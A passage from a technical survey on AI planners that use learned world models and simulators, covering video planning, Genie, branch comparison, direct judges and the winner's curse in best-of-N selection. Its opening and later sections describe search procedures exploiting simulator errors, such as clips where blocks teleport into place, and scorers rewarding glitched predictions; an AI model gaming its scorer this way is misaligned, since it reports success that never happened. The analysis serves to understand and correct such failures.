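Du and colleagues report that the search exploited errors in the video model. It could select clips in which important objects had teleported into their intended positions, or in which the final picture did not show the parts of the board that were still wrong. One reason is that the scorer rates a single picture, where a block that jumped into place looks the same as one the robot pushed there. Du and colleagues suggest that scoring the full video could partly fix this.

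Their remedy was to discard any clip that raised the score by more than a fixed threshold. A robot pushing blocks can make only limited progress in a short clip, so a very large gain probably means something impossible happened. This limits the size of an exploited error but can't remove smaller ones. Suppose an ordinary clip brings the goal 10 steps closer and the threshold is 30. A clip in which a block jumps far enough to save 25 steps passes the filter and still scores higher than the ordinary ones. The approach also depends on knowing how much progress one action can make. On a website, a single click may finish the task, so a large gain doesn't indicate an error.

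The main experiments show the value of the scorer and the search, but not how much the filter helped, because none of them removes it. To evaluate the video plans in the table, Du and colleagues generated 50 videos for each method and task and judged by eye whether each video solved the task. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks that the simulated robot completed.

| Task | UniPi videos | Videos without the scorer | Videos with full search | Robot, full search | Robot, best other method |
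|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move blocks to an area | 2 | 10 | 58 | 64 | 22 |
| Group by colour | 4 | 42 | 98 | 92 | 26 |
| Make a line | 2 | 8 | 66 | 16 | 4 |

Searching and scoring made a large difference, even though the simulator could be exploited. The videos closely matched execution except for lines, where two-thirds of the videos appeared to solve the task but the robot completed only 16 percent. Some videos may have shown movements that the robot couldn't reproduce, and the controller may have lacked the precision needed for a straight line. The amount of search may also have differed between the two tests.

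More search helped the line task in both settings. On pictures of the real board, the share of successful videos rose from 4 percent with one clip per round to 56 percent with two beams and 16 clips each. When the simulated robot executed its plans, completion rose from 0 percent with the smallest search to 16 percent with the largest, which also planned two rounds ahead instead of one. At this scale, the extra candidates evidently included more good plans than successful exploits, though the filter was used throughout.

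The robot also succeeded more often when its controller followed the video closely. On the colour task, it succeeded in 92 percent of trials when the controller tried to match every frame, and in 66 percent when the controller tried to match only the last frame of each clip.

Objects still appeared from nowhere or teleported in some generated videos. Du and colleagues expected that larger video models, more training data or training with feedback on physics could help.

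### Genie and worlds that respond to input

The model in *Video Language Planning* generates a whole clip from an instruction, with no further input. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a world frame by frame and accept new input along the way. Genie 1 and Genie 2, both from 2024, could generate new environments for agents. Willison (2024) describes Genie 2 as effectively a game engine driven by generative AI that turns any image into a 3D environment the user can explore. Genie 2 ran for at most 20 seconds and not in real time, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*.

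*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a version that runs in real time at 24 frames per second. The model generates each frame from the description of the world, the frames so far and the latest input, without a separate 3D map. If the user returns to a building after a minute, the model has to recover the building's appearance from what it generated about 1,400 frames earlier. Errors tend to accumulate when each frame depends on previous ones, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter say the worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute.

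Google released Genie 4 to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and speech, and users can type changes while the world is running. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. In its own description, DeepMind says the model supports a few minutes of continuous interaction but gives no figure for consistency.

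Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* also lists the model's limits. Visual details can drift and objects may fail to persist, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around. Interactions among several independent agents remain difficult to simulate, and the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. A planner would have to allow for these limits. If an object disappears when the camera turns away, for example, a scorer could wrongly count its absence as progress, much as with the hidden blocks in *Video Language Planning*.

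DeepMind's published uses of generated worlds are mostly for training and testing agents. Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed SIMA, DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual worlds, in worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals to reach. SIMA chose navigation actions, and Genie generated what followed without receiving the goal. SIMA acted inside Genie's worlds rather than using them to preview several actions and then execute the best one elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a later version, SIMA 2, can improve itself over time. The car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a specialised model for driving simulation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which cites Wikipedia.

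In a robotics experiment with Genie 4, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie receives the steps as text captions while it renders the scene. This previews one plan, and the Genie 4 announcement doesn't mention alternative plans or a score. Neither this announcement nor the one for Genie 3 describes an agent that scores candidate actions inside Genie at decision time, though this experiment comes closest.

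The way Genie 4 works with Gemini could make such previews too favourable. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene, breaks tasks into steps and checks whether each is complete. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that Gemini also steers the scene between the user's inputs. Steering suits storytelling, where the user wants the next event to happen as described, but robot planning requires predicting whether it would happen. If Gemini steers the scene towards completing a step, the preview may show a success that the robot couldn't achieve. The SIMA test avoided this problem by not giving the simulator the goal.

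### Comparing branches before acting

Two systems from 2026 predict the results of several possible courses of action before they act. In *ParallelWorld* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planner proposes actions for a robot or a movable camera, and a verifier compares the predicted results and removes the less promising branches. The planner then decides whether to look another step ahead. When it stops, the system executes the first action of the preferred branch and plans again.

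Their detailed results come from ESI-Bench, a set of spatial questions that an agent answers by moving around and handling objects. ParallelWorld beat an agent that chose one action at a time on 26 of 28 types of question. When part of an object was out of sight, accuracy rose from 57.9 to 77.9 percent. But the system achieved these gains by trying each branch in the benchmark's own simulation software, not in a learned simulator, and restoring the earlier state afterwards. Chen and colleagues explain that a learned model would have had to guess the information the agent was looking for. For example, if the question is what lies behind a box, an image generator can fill the space with something plausible, and the agent would then be using invented evidence.

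The results therefore show what comparing branches can achieve when the predictions are exact. Even then, accuracy on questions about rigid containers fell from 60 to 50 percent, and errors in a learned simulator can't explain that drop. ParallelWorld does use an image generator for robot manipulation, where the goal is to change the scene, and Chen and colleagues report improvements there too. The system uses the task instruction to turn each action into a written prompt, so the image generator may receive hints about the desired outcome.

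*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, which uses one model to propose actions, draw their results and compare them. Its tests include Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. After training on puzzles with two boxes, the model solved 40 percent of puzzles with four, even though it was shown the real board only once every five moves. A version of the model that learned to produce actions without images solved 2 percent.

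The developers then replaced Agima's predicted images with others to see how much the predictions mattered. The table gives success rates with a real observation every five actions. In PushT, the agent pushes a shape to a target position.

| Images available while planning | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separately trained model) | 2 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| Blank | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
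| Agima's own predictions | 40 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| True results of the proposed actions | 43 | 81 | 69 | 47 |

The last two rows show that inaccurate predictions lowered the agent's performance by 44 percentage points in Pacman but only 3 in Sokoban. Even with perfect images, the agent left more than half of the Sokoban puzzles unsolved, so most failures there came from its choice of actions.

In these tests Agima followed a single line of imagined moves. In other tests, with no real observations along the way, a version that compared two complete plans did better on many puzzles designed to penalize careless moves. On two-box Sokoban puzzles with possible deadlocks, success rose from 22 to 60 percent. Comparing plans didn't help on four-box puzzles, which were the furthest from the training data, and success went from 27 to 24 percent. Checking alternatives to individual moves raised success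 to only 30 percent with two boxes, but it also helped with four, raising success to 32 percent.

The developers also trained Agima by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether the executed plan solved the real puzzle. Unlike the controller in the Doom experiment, Agima therefore got no reward for a plan that worked only in the images it generated.

After this training, Agima learned to imagine one plan first and to consider another only if it predicted that the first would fail. This saves computation, but the agent still accepts failing plans that the simulator wrongly shows succeeding. Suppose that one plan in ten would work, and that the simulator shows success for every working plan and for 5 percent of the failing ones. About 69 percent of the plans that the agent accepts would then work. On harder puzzles, where only one plan in fifty would work, the figure would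 drop to 29 percent with the same simulator.

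## Does imagining an outcome beat judging the action directly?

A planner could skip the simulator and have the scorer rate each action directly. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* that an ideal scorer would do just as well without the simulator. A simulator computes its prediction from information the agent already has, so the prediction adds no new evidence about what will happen.

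Lee and colleagues study agents that do machine-learning engineering. Such an agent writes many candidate programs and keeps the one that scores best, but running a single program can take hours. ForeAgent saves time by having a language model read two programs, reason about how each would train, and predict which will score better. Lee and colleagues replace the language model with a judge that gives the probability that one program will beat the other, without describing how they would train.

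### Why a prediction adds no evidence

Let *X* be everything the agent knows before it acts, including the task and the candidates. Given *X*, each candidate *k* has a probability η*ₖ*(*X*) of turning out best and an expected true value *Qₖ*(*X*), which is its average value over the possible outcomes.

Lee and colleagues define a "world-model selector" as a procedure that generates a prediction from an input *X*, then uses both *X* and the prediction to choose a candidate. This definition covers both the planning loop and a language model that reasons in text before it answers. A "World Reward Model" assigns each candidate a probability or score directly from *X* and picks the highest.

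The theorem assumes that, once *X* is fixed, the prediction is independent of the real outcome. The simulator can be any size and reason for any length of time, but it can't gather new evidence, for example by training a program on part of the data. If π*ₖ*(*X*) is the probability that the planner picks candidate *k* after reading the prediction, then

$$\sum_k \pi_k(X)\,Q_k(X) \;\le\; \max_k Q_k(X)$$

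The left side is the expected true value of the planner's choice. It is a weighted average of the candidates' expected values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. An ideal direct judge always picks the candidate with the largest expected value, so its choice has an expected value equal to the right side. The same argument applies to the probability of picking the winner, with η in place of *Q*.

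Suppose that when an agent sees a particular shop's front page, clicking "Electronics" is the better action in 70 percent of cases and typing "Disk" is better in the other 30 percent. A judge that always picks "Electronics" is right 70 percent of the time, while a planner whose simulated pages lead it to pick "Electronics" 80 percent of the time and "Disk" otherwise is right 62 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The planner could do better only if its simulated pages favoured "Disk" in the cases where "Disk" was better, and nothing the agent can see identifies those cases.

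Predictions can also make the choice worse. Lee and colleagues give an example in which a run can produce one mark for success and ten irrelevant marks. Program A succeeds 80 percent of the time and produces each irrelevant mark 10 percent of the time, while program B does so 30 and 90 percent of the time. A simple simulator that describes each program with a single rate, fitted to all eleven marks, gives A about 0.16 and B about 0.85, so the planner always picks the worse program. If the same simulator were fitted only to the success mark, the planner would pick A.

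A more flexible simulator could learn separate rates and avoid this mistake, so the example shows only that the problem is possible. Lee and colleagues compare the example with the web simulator of Chae and colleagues. When that simulator had to predict whole pages, the agent did worse with it than without a simulator.

### A judge trained on real results

To test the idea, Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 pairs of programs, each labelled with the one that scored higher when run. The table shows how often each judge picked the better program. The sets of test pairs overlap but aren't identical.

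| Judge | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, answering directly | 52.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning first | 53.1 |
| ForeCritic's starting model, before training | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning first | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning first | 61.5 |
| ForeCritic | 79.4 |

These results are strong evidence for training a judge on real outcomes, but weaker evidence against simulation, because no simulator in the table learned from the same 5,000 pairs. Reasoning added 0.3 points between the two Qwen rows, the only comparison that isolates its effect, but that comparison used one small model limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens.

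ForeCritic's accuracy also depends on how familiar the material is. Its training data includes all 26 test tasks and many of the test programs. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it, it was right 71.5 percent of the time. On 91 pairs of programs that ForeAgent wrote for a different set of tasks, ForeCritic was right in 70.3 percent of judgments and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 63.7 percent, a difference too small to be statistically significant in that sample.

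Lee and colleagues then put ForeCritic into three agents. Two of them, AIDE and ML-Master, normally run their candidates, so only the ForeAgent test compares direct judging with predicted outcomes. ForeAgent's average time per task fell from 4,111 to 884 seconds, and its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.607. The score is hard to interpret because it averages different measures across ten tasks, including three where lower is better, and each task was run only once. Direct judging also didn't always raise the score. With Jev, a fast direct judge that is right on 56 percent of pairs, ForeAgent's average fell to 0.472.

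### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares ideal deciders, which work out everything that *X* implies, however much computation that takes. Real models can't do this. The product of two three-digit numbers adds no information to the numbers themselves, yet most people get it right more often if they write out the steps. A model with limited computation may likewise judge an action better after writing out its consequences. Lee and colleagues accept this, and say that experiments are needed to find out which approach gets closer to the ideal.

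WebDreamer's test without a simulator supports the reply, because GPT-4o chose much better when it described each outcome before rating it. In the corresponding test by Chae and colleagues, simulation added eight successes in 200 tasks, but this result is harder to interpret. Four of the eight came from one site, GitLab. The simulator had also been trained on the test sites, while the scorer had been trained on a different benchmark, so the gain may have come from the extra training data rather than from imagining the outcome.

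In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, a small language model proposed four actions, and a simulator predicted the next observation for each. A critic, which is a scorer trained here on earlier games, then estimated the chance of eventual success from each predicted observation. The agent took the action with the highest estimate.

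| How the agent chose | Games won (%) |
|---|---|
| Took the first proposal | 54.4 |
| Majority vote among the four proposals | 56.9 |
| Critic, with outcomes from an untrained simulator | 61.7 |
| Critic, with outcomes from a trained simulator | 66.4 |
| Critic, with the real outcomes | 70.4 |

The majority vote controls for the advantage of sampling several actions, but not for the critic, which had learned from real results and played no part in the vote. A critic trained to rate actions directly might have achieved some of the same gain. The difference between the two simulators is easier to attribute because the agent and the critic stayed the same, and it shows that better predictions led to better choices.

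Gao and colleagues also recorded which action the simulator and critic preferred at 8,042 decisions, then trained the agent on those preferences so that it could choose without the simulator. The training included no reward for winning. The agent's success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1 to 65.3 percent, close to the 66.4 percent it had reached with the simulator. Training on majority votes instead left it at 56.9 percent. Lee and colleagues prove that some direct judge can reproduce the choices of any world-model selector, and here the trained agent came close. Simulation was still useful because it produced the training preferences.

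### Agents that could consult an accurate simulator

An accurate prediction helps only if the agent uses it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that accept images and text a simulator they could consult before acting. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find their way through 3D scenes, control a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct. It also supplied new evidence, so the theorem does not apply here.

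In one version of the test the models weren't told about the simulator, in another using it was optional, and in a third their instructions required them to simulate actions before executing them. The table gives percentages of episodes.

| Model | Used the optional simulator | Success without it | Success, optional | Success, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
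| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 | 38 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99 | 35 | 27 | 23 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 | 24 |

Access to correct predictions made six of the nine models worse. GPT-5 gained the most on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent even though it used the simulator in only a fifth of the games. One wrong step there ends the game, so checking a single move at the right time can prevent a loss.

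Qian and colleagues conclude that the models lack what they call foresight governance, the ability to decide what to simulate, how to interpret the result and when to act on it. They had GPT-4o label the reasons simulation helped or hurt in each case, and its main label agreed with human judgments in 82 percent of the 60 cases they checked. In the agent tasks, the models often planned repeatedly without making progress or got stuck in loops of actions. The models also succeeded less often in episodes with more simulator calls, though this may be because harder episodes prompted more calls.

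The test's turn limit probably explains part of the decline. Each episode allowed 15 turns, and in the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate in the navigation task, it averaged 13.9 simulator calls in 14.7 turns, which left less than one turn per episode for moving. Its success rate fell from 26 to 5 percent.

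Gao and colleagues' agent also had access to real outcomes in one version of their test, and its success rate rose by 13.5 points over majority voting. But the program simulated every distinct proposal without using any of the agent's turns, and the critic gave each outcome a numerical score, so the agent didn't have to decide when to simulate or how to interpret the result. The contrast suggests that a fixed procedure can get more from a simulator than a model that has to decide for itself how to use it.

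Qian and colleagues also tested questions about pictures, with the video generator Wan2.1 as the simulator. Apart from the two Llama models, every model used it for fewer than one question in ten and changed in average accuracy by at most a point. GPT-5 never used it, yet its score on each of the four question sets changed by a point, so differences of that size are probably noise. Replacing Wan2.1 with the stronger Wan2.2 made almost no difference for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator's quality wasn't the main problem, but these two models had almost never used the weaker simulator, so a better one had little chance to help.

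### When an imagined outcome is likely to help

Imagining an outcome is most useful when the outcome follows from what the agent can already see but takes some work to derive. On the frozen lake, Qian and colleagues removed the simulator and had GPT-5 write a prediction before each move. Its success rate rose from 77 to 82 percent. That is a gain of only three or four games if there were 64, as the reported usage rates imply, but the prompt gave GPT-5 no new evidence about the lake. In ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues' trained simulator exactly predicted 99.7 percent of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen.

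A simulator can also help if it has learned from data that the direct judge hasn't. Every step an agent takes, even in a failed attempt, shows what an action does and can be used to train a simulator, whereas a direct judge has to be trained on final results. The case for a simulator is weaker where researchers have thousands of those results, as with ForeCritic's programs, because a direct judge can learn from them. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a realistic environment may be too large to fit in one prompt, so even a trained simulator may lack the facts that determine the result if its prompt is fixed. Looking up those facts would add real evidence, although a direct judge could use them too.

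How the agent uses the prediction also matters. Qian and colleagues found that models answering questions about pictures tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, the simulator could produce a plausible picture that supported it. The paper recommends simulating several possibilities and comparing them. But small differences in score are unreliable. Even with real outcomes, Gao and colleagues' critic ranked only 53 percent of pairs correctly in the half where its two scores were closest, compared with 71 percent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

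Predictions are least reliable when the outcome depends on something the agent can't see. Gao and colleagues' simulator was exactly right for only 26 percent of observations that revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed cabinet. Its guesses could still be useful, because they reflected where objects usually are. But if the simulator happens to predict that the missing mug is in one of two similar closed cabinets, the critic will rate opening that cabinet as if the agent had found the mug.

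## Why is the best imagined outcome usually overrated?

The simulator's guess about the missing mug happened to err in favour of one cabinet. Whenever an agent picks the option with the highest score, it is more likely to pick one whose score is too high, even if the scorer does not overrate options on average.

Suppose three candidates are all truly worth 0, and each score contains a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three scores will still average 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that decision-makers who take such estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed.

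If each candidate's score is right on average, the truly best candidate's score averages out to its true value. The winner is the candidate with the highest score, so it scores at least as high as the truly best one. On average, then, the winner's score is at least as high as the best true value, which the winner's own true value can't exceed. The winner's score is therefore at least as high as its true value on average, and usually higher. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or independent of one another.

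### How much the winner disappoints

Candidates usually differ in how good they are. Suppose each candidate's true value *v* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a candidate worth 2 is better than about 98 percent of the others. The score is *x* = *v* + *e*, where *e* is an independent normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of *s*.

The two parts are independent, so their variances add, and each predicted score has a variance of 1 + *s*². The scores are therefore distributed like standard normal numbers multiplied by √(1 + *s*²). If *M* is the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers, the winner's predicted score averages *M*√(1 + *s*²).

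Only part of a high score reflects a high true value. True differences account for a share 1/(1 + *s*²) of the variance in the scores, and with normal distributions the expected true value of a candidate that scores *x* is *x*/(1 + *s*²). The planner chose the winner by its score alone, so the same fraction applies to it. Multiplying the winner's average score by this fraction gives its average true value:

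$$\text{predicted} = M\sqrt{1+s^2}, \qquad \text{true} = \frac{M}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

With *s* = 1, the errors vary as much as the true values do, and the winner is worth half its score.

| Candidates | Winner's predicted score | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate (*M*) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 0.52 |
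| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |

The true value of the winner of 100 candidates falls short of its score by 1.77, compared with 1.25 for the winner of 16, but the winner of 100 is still the better action. A larger set contains better candidates, and even a noisy scorer captures some of that improvement. Regret also grows, because the best candidate improves faster than the one the planner picks. Under these assumptions, adding candidates never lowers the expected true value, although the returns diminish. Going from 16 candidates to 100 takes about six times as many simulations and raises the expected true value by about 0.5.

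Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a more general version of this result and identify it with the breeder's equation from genetics. A farmer who breeds from the heaviest animals gets offspring that are heavier than average but lighter than their parents, because some of the parents' weight was luck. Hu and Tang tested the relation on language models that rewrote their own instructions, producing four new versions at a time and scoring them on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over its group's average was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and several sizes of question set, the normal formula predicted this share with an average error of 6.4 percentage points.

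There is evidence that a wider search can help robot planners too. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) executed the action sequences that two released models had considered and compared the scores with what happened. It reports that the scores were informative but unreliable, and that a wider search with the same scoring method still raised success.

### Disappointment and regret

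The top-scoring candidate may still be the right choice even if its score is too high. The table gives simulation results for three candidates whose scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The results come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* their paper (2007). It replaced the original disappointment figures, most of which were too low.

| Gap between the true values | Winner overrated by | Best candidate chosen (%) |
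|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98 |

The winner is most overrated when the candidates are equally good, but then the agent loses nothing whichever one it picks. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, points out that regret depends only on which option the decision-maker picks, not on its estimated value.

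The estimate does matter if the agent uses it for anything besides ranking. Suppose an agent is allowed to place an order without asking the user whenever its best plan scores above 2. With *s* = 1 and 16 candidates, the top-scoring plan averages 2.50, which is above the threshold, but its true value averages only 1.25.

A cut-off can cause disappointment even when there is only one candidate. If an action is truly worth −1 and its score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, an agent that acts only on positive scores will take the action about 16 percent of the time. Hu and Tang's calculation implies that when it does, the score is too high by an average of 1.53.

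### When more candidates do harm

Now suppose that one candidate in a hundred triggers a glitch in the simulator, for example an imagined page showing that the shop has already accepted the order. The scorer gives this candidate 10, far above the other scores, but its true value is −1. The other candidates still have standard normal true values, and their scores are exactly right.

If none of the N candidates triggers the glitch, the planner picks the truly best one, which is worth *M* on average. If at least one does, the planner picks a glitch and gets −1. The chance of avoiding it is 0.99 multiplied by itself N times, so the expected true value is

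$$V(N) = 0.99^N M - (1 - 0.99^N)$$

| Candidates | Chance of no glitch | Calculation | Expected true value | Average predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9606 | 0.9606 × 1.029 − 0.0394 | 0.95 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 0.8515 | 0.8515 × 1.766 − 0.1485 | 1.36 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 0.3660 | 0.3660 × 2.508 − 0.6340 | 0.28 | 7.26 |

The true value peaks at 16 or 17 candidates. Beyond about 130, the agent would do better to pick a candidate at random. But the predicted score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that score would conclude that more search was helping.

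Whether this scorer is better than the noisy one with *s* = 1 depends on how many candidates the planner compares. With four candidates, its choices are worth 0.95 on average, compared with 0.73 for the noisy scorer. With 100 candidates, its choices are worth 0.28, compared with 1.77. It does worse with 100 candidates even though it is much better by most ordinary measures. It puts about 98 percent of pairs of candidates in the right order, compared with 75 percent for the noisy scorer, and its average error is 0.11, compared with 0.80.

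*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for best-of-N. If two scorers differ only on the top-scoring fraction *d* of candidates, the expected true values of their choices differ by at most the range of possible true values multiplied by 1 − (1 − *d*)^N, which is the chance that the sample includes a candidate from that fraction. A defect there has little effect until N is around 1/*d*, which is 100 for a glitch that affects one candidate in a hundred. A developer who tested this planner with four candidates would encounter the glitch in only 4 percent of decisions.

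Large errors can be extreme cases of ordinary noise as well as the result of a separate glitch. How quickly these noise errors become rarer as they get larger determines whether more search eventually stops helping. Suppose every candidate is worth either 0 or 1, and one scores 10. Its error is 9 if it is worth 1, or 10 if it is worth 0.

With normal errors and a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the high score is strong evidence for the better candidate. With a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off more slowly, and a scale of 1, the ratio is only 2.7, however high the score. With a heavy-tailed distribution in which the likelihood of an error falls with the cube of its size, the ratio is 1.4, and it drops to 1.03 for a score of 100, which is then almost no evidence about the candidate.

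Gui and colleagues prove that the effect of increasing N depends on how the errors are distributed, assuming that true values are bounded and errors are independent of them. With normal errors, the winner's expected true value keeps rising towards the highest possible value. With Laplace errors, it levels off below that. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the value of an average candidate.

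The result is worse if bad candidates have the largest errors, as in the glitch example, where the large error always belongs to a candidate worth −1. Gui and colleagues show that in that case even normally distributed noise can make best-of-N do worse than a random choice. Something similar seems likely in simulators, where an action that a website doesn't support may be both useless and hard to predict. Experiments with language models, including some in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), have found that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows.

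These calculations also assume that the planner draws its candidates independently of the simulator's errors. The cross-entropy search in V-JEPA 2 doesn't draw them independently, so a glitch in the simulator could harm its plans more than the formula suggests.

### Which errors affect the choice

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses planners that use visual simulators. It counts only error that varies between candidates, because an error shared by all of them doesn't change their order. For *N* candidates of similar true value, with independent normal errors of standard deviation *s*, the paper estimates that the highest-scoring candidate is overrated by about *s*√(2 log *N*). The estimate is meant for large *N*. With *s* = 1, it gives 3.03 for 100 candidates, where the exact figure is 2.51. Hu and Tang note that for four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

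A simulator can apply the same assumption to every candidate plan and still overrate only some of them. For example, one that assumes every button works overrates only the plans that rely on broken buttons.

Random error changes each time the simulator runs. If the planner simulates the same click four times and averages the scores, the variance of this error falls to a quarter. With *s* = 1 and 16 candidates, this raises the expected true value of the top-scoring candidate from 1.25 to 1.58. Repeating simulations leaves fewer for new candidates, but it can still give a better result. With 100 simulations, scoring 50 candidates twice each gives an expected true value of 1.84, slightly more than the 1.77 from scoring 100 candidates once.

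Averaging repeated simulator runs does not remove systematic error, or bias. If the simulator always adds the same nonexistent product to a page, averaging a thousand runs only makes the planner more confident that the product exists. If half of the error variance in the example is systematic, averaging cannot raise the expected true value of the 16-candidate winner above 1.44, compared with 1.77 for perfect scores.

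*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a planning procedure that handles random error and model bias separately. It averages each action's score over several simulated runs and keeps an allowance for the model's bias. If another action scores within twice this allowance of the top-scoring action, the procedure treats the choice as unsettled, because the top action could be overrated by the full allowance and the other underrated by the same amount. The planner then doubles the number of runs and adds candidate actions that the training data support. The extra runs can settle a comparison that was close because of random error, but if the problem is model bias, the actions may remain impossible to separate.

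A second model used as a check can also miss systematic error. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study organisations that use a predictive model to choose among decisions and then to estimate the gains. They built an artificial refugee-matching problem in which no assignment of refugees to cities could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. The usual method still estimated gains of around 60 percent.

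Bastani and colleagues also give theoretical examples in which the false gain remains even though the model is accurate on test data and a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the choices. Standard training methods pull a model's estimates towards zero where it has little data. Two models trained this way can share biases in the same places, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are right. Similarly, two web simulators trained on similar browsing data might both be wrong about an unusual checkout page.

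A language model that both predicts and scores an outcome may repeat its own mistake. In Chae and colleagues' search-box example, the simulator failed to account for text that the agent had left in the box. If the same model rates the predicted page, it may make the same error and find nothing wrong with the results. Suppose the simulator and the scorer each contribute an error with a variance of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the total error variance is 1, and the highest-scoring of 16 candidates has a predicted score of 2.50 and a true value of 1.25. If the errors are identical, the total error variance is 2, which raises the predicted score to 3.06 and lowers the true value to 1.02.

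### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat every score as a noisy estimate and combine it with a prior, an expectation about the candidate formed before seeing its score. A very high score then counts partly as evidence of a good candidate and partly as evidence of a large error. Suppose the true values of such candidates average *m* with a standard deviation of *t*, and the score of candidate *i* has a normal error with a standard deviation of *s*ᵢ. The corrected estimate is

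$$m + \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s_i^2}\,(x_i - m)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves each score towards *m*, moving unreliable scores further. With *m* = 0 and *t* = *s*ᵢ = 1, it halves every score. The average winning score among 16 candidates falls from 2.50 to 1.25, which is the winner's average true value, so the expected disappointment disappears. But the planner still picks the same candidate, because halving every score doesn't change their order.

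Shrinkage can change the agent's choice if some scores are less reliable than others. In the online shop, "Electronics" scored 0.8 and the misleading "Clearance" link 0.9. Suppose the true values of links on such pages average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that the error in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 for "Electronics", a familiar kind of link, and 0.4 for "Clearance", which could lead to almost anything. The scores then shrink to 0.74 for "Electronics" and 0.58 for "Clearance", so the agent clicks "Electronics".

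The correction works only if the planner knows that the prediction for "Clearance" is less reliable. If it assumes an error of 0.1 for both links, the prediction for "Clearance" shrinks only to 0.82, and the planner chooses that link. Running the simulator repeatedly would reveal its random error but not its bias. A developer has to estimate the bias by comparing predictions with real outcomes for similar actions, but few such outcomes exist for unfamiliar actions, where the bias is likely to be largest.

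The prior can also be wrong. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the Bayesian correction loses its guarantee if the assumed prior differs from the real one. For instance, an average taken from familiar links would be too high for unfamiliar ones if those tend to fail. One way to address this is to estimate the prior from the data, as Hu and Tang did using the spread of scores within each group of rewritten instructions. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 percentage points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6. But in a larger study, decision rules that used shrinkage did no better over whole runs than accepting any version that scored higher.

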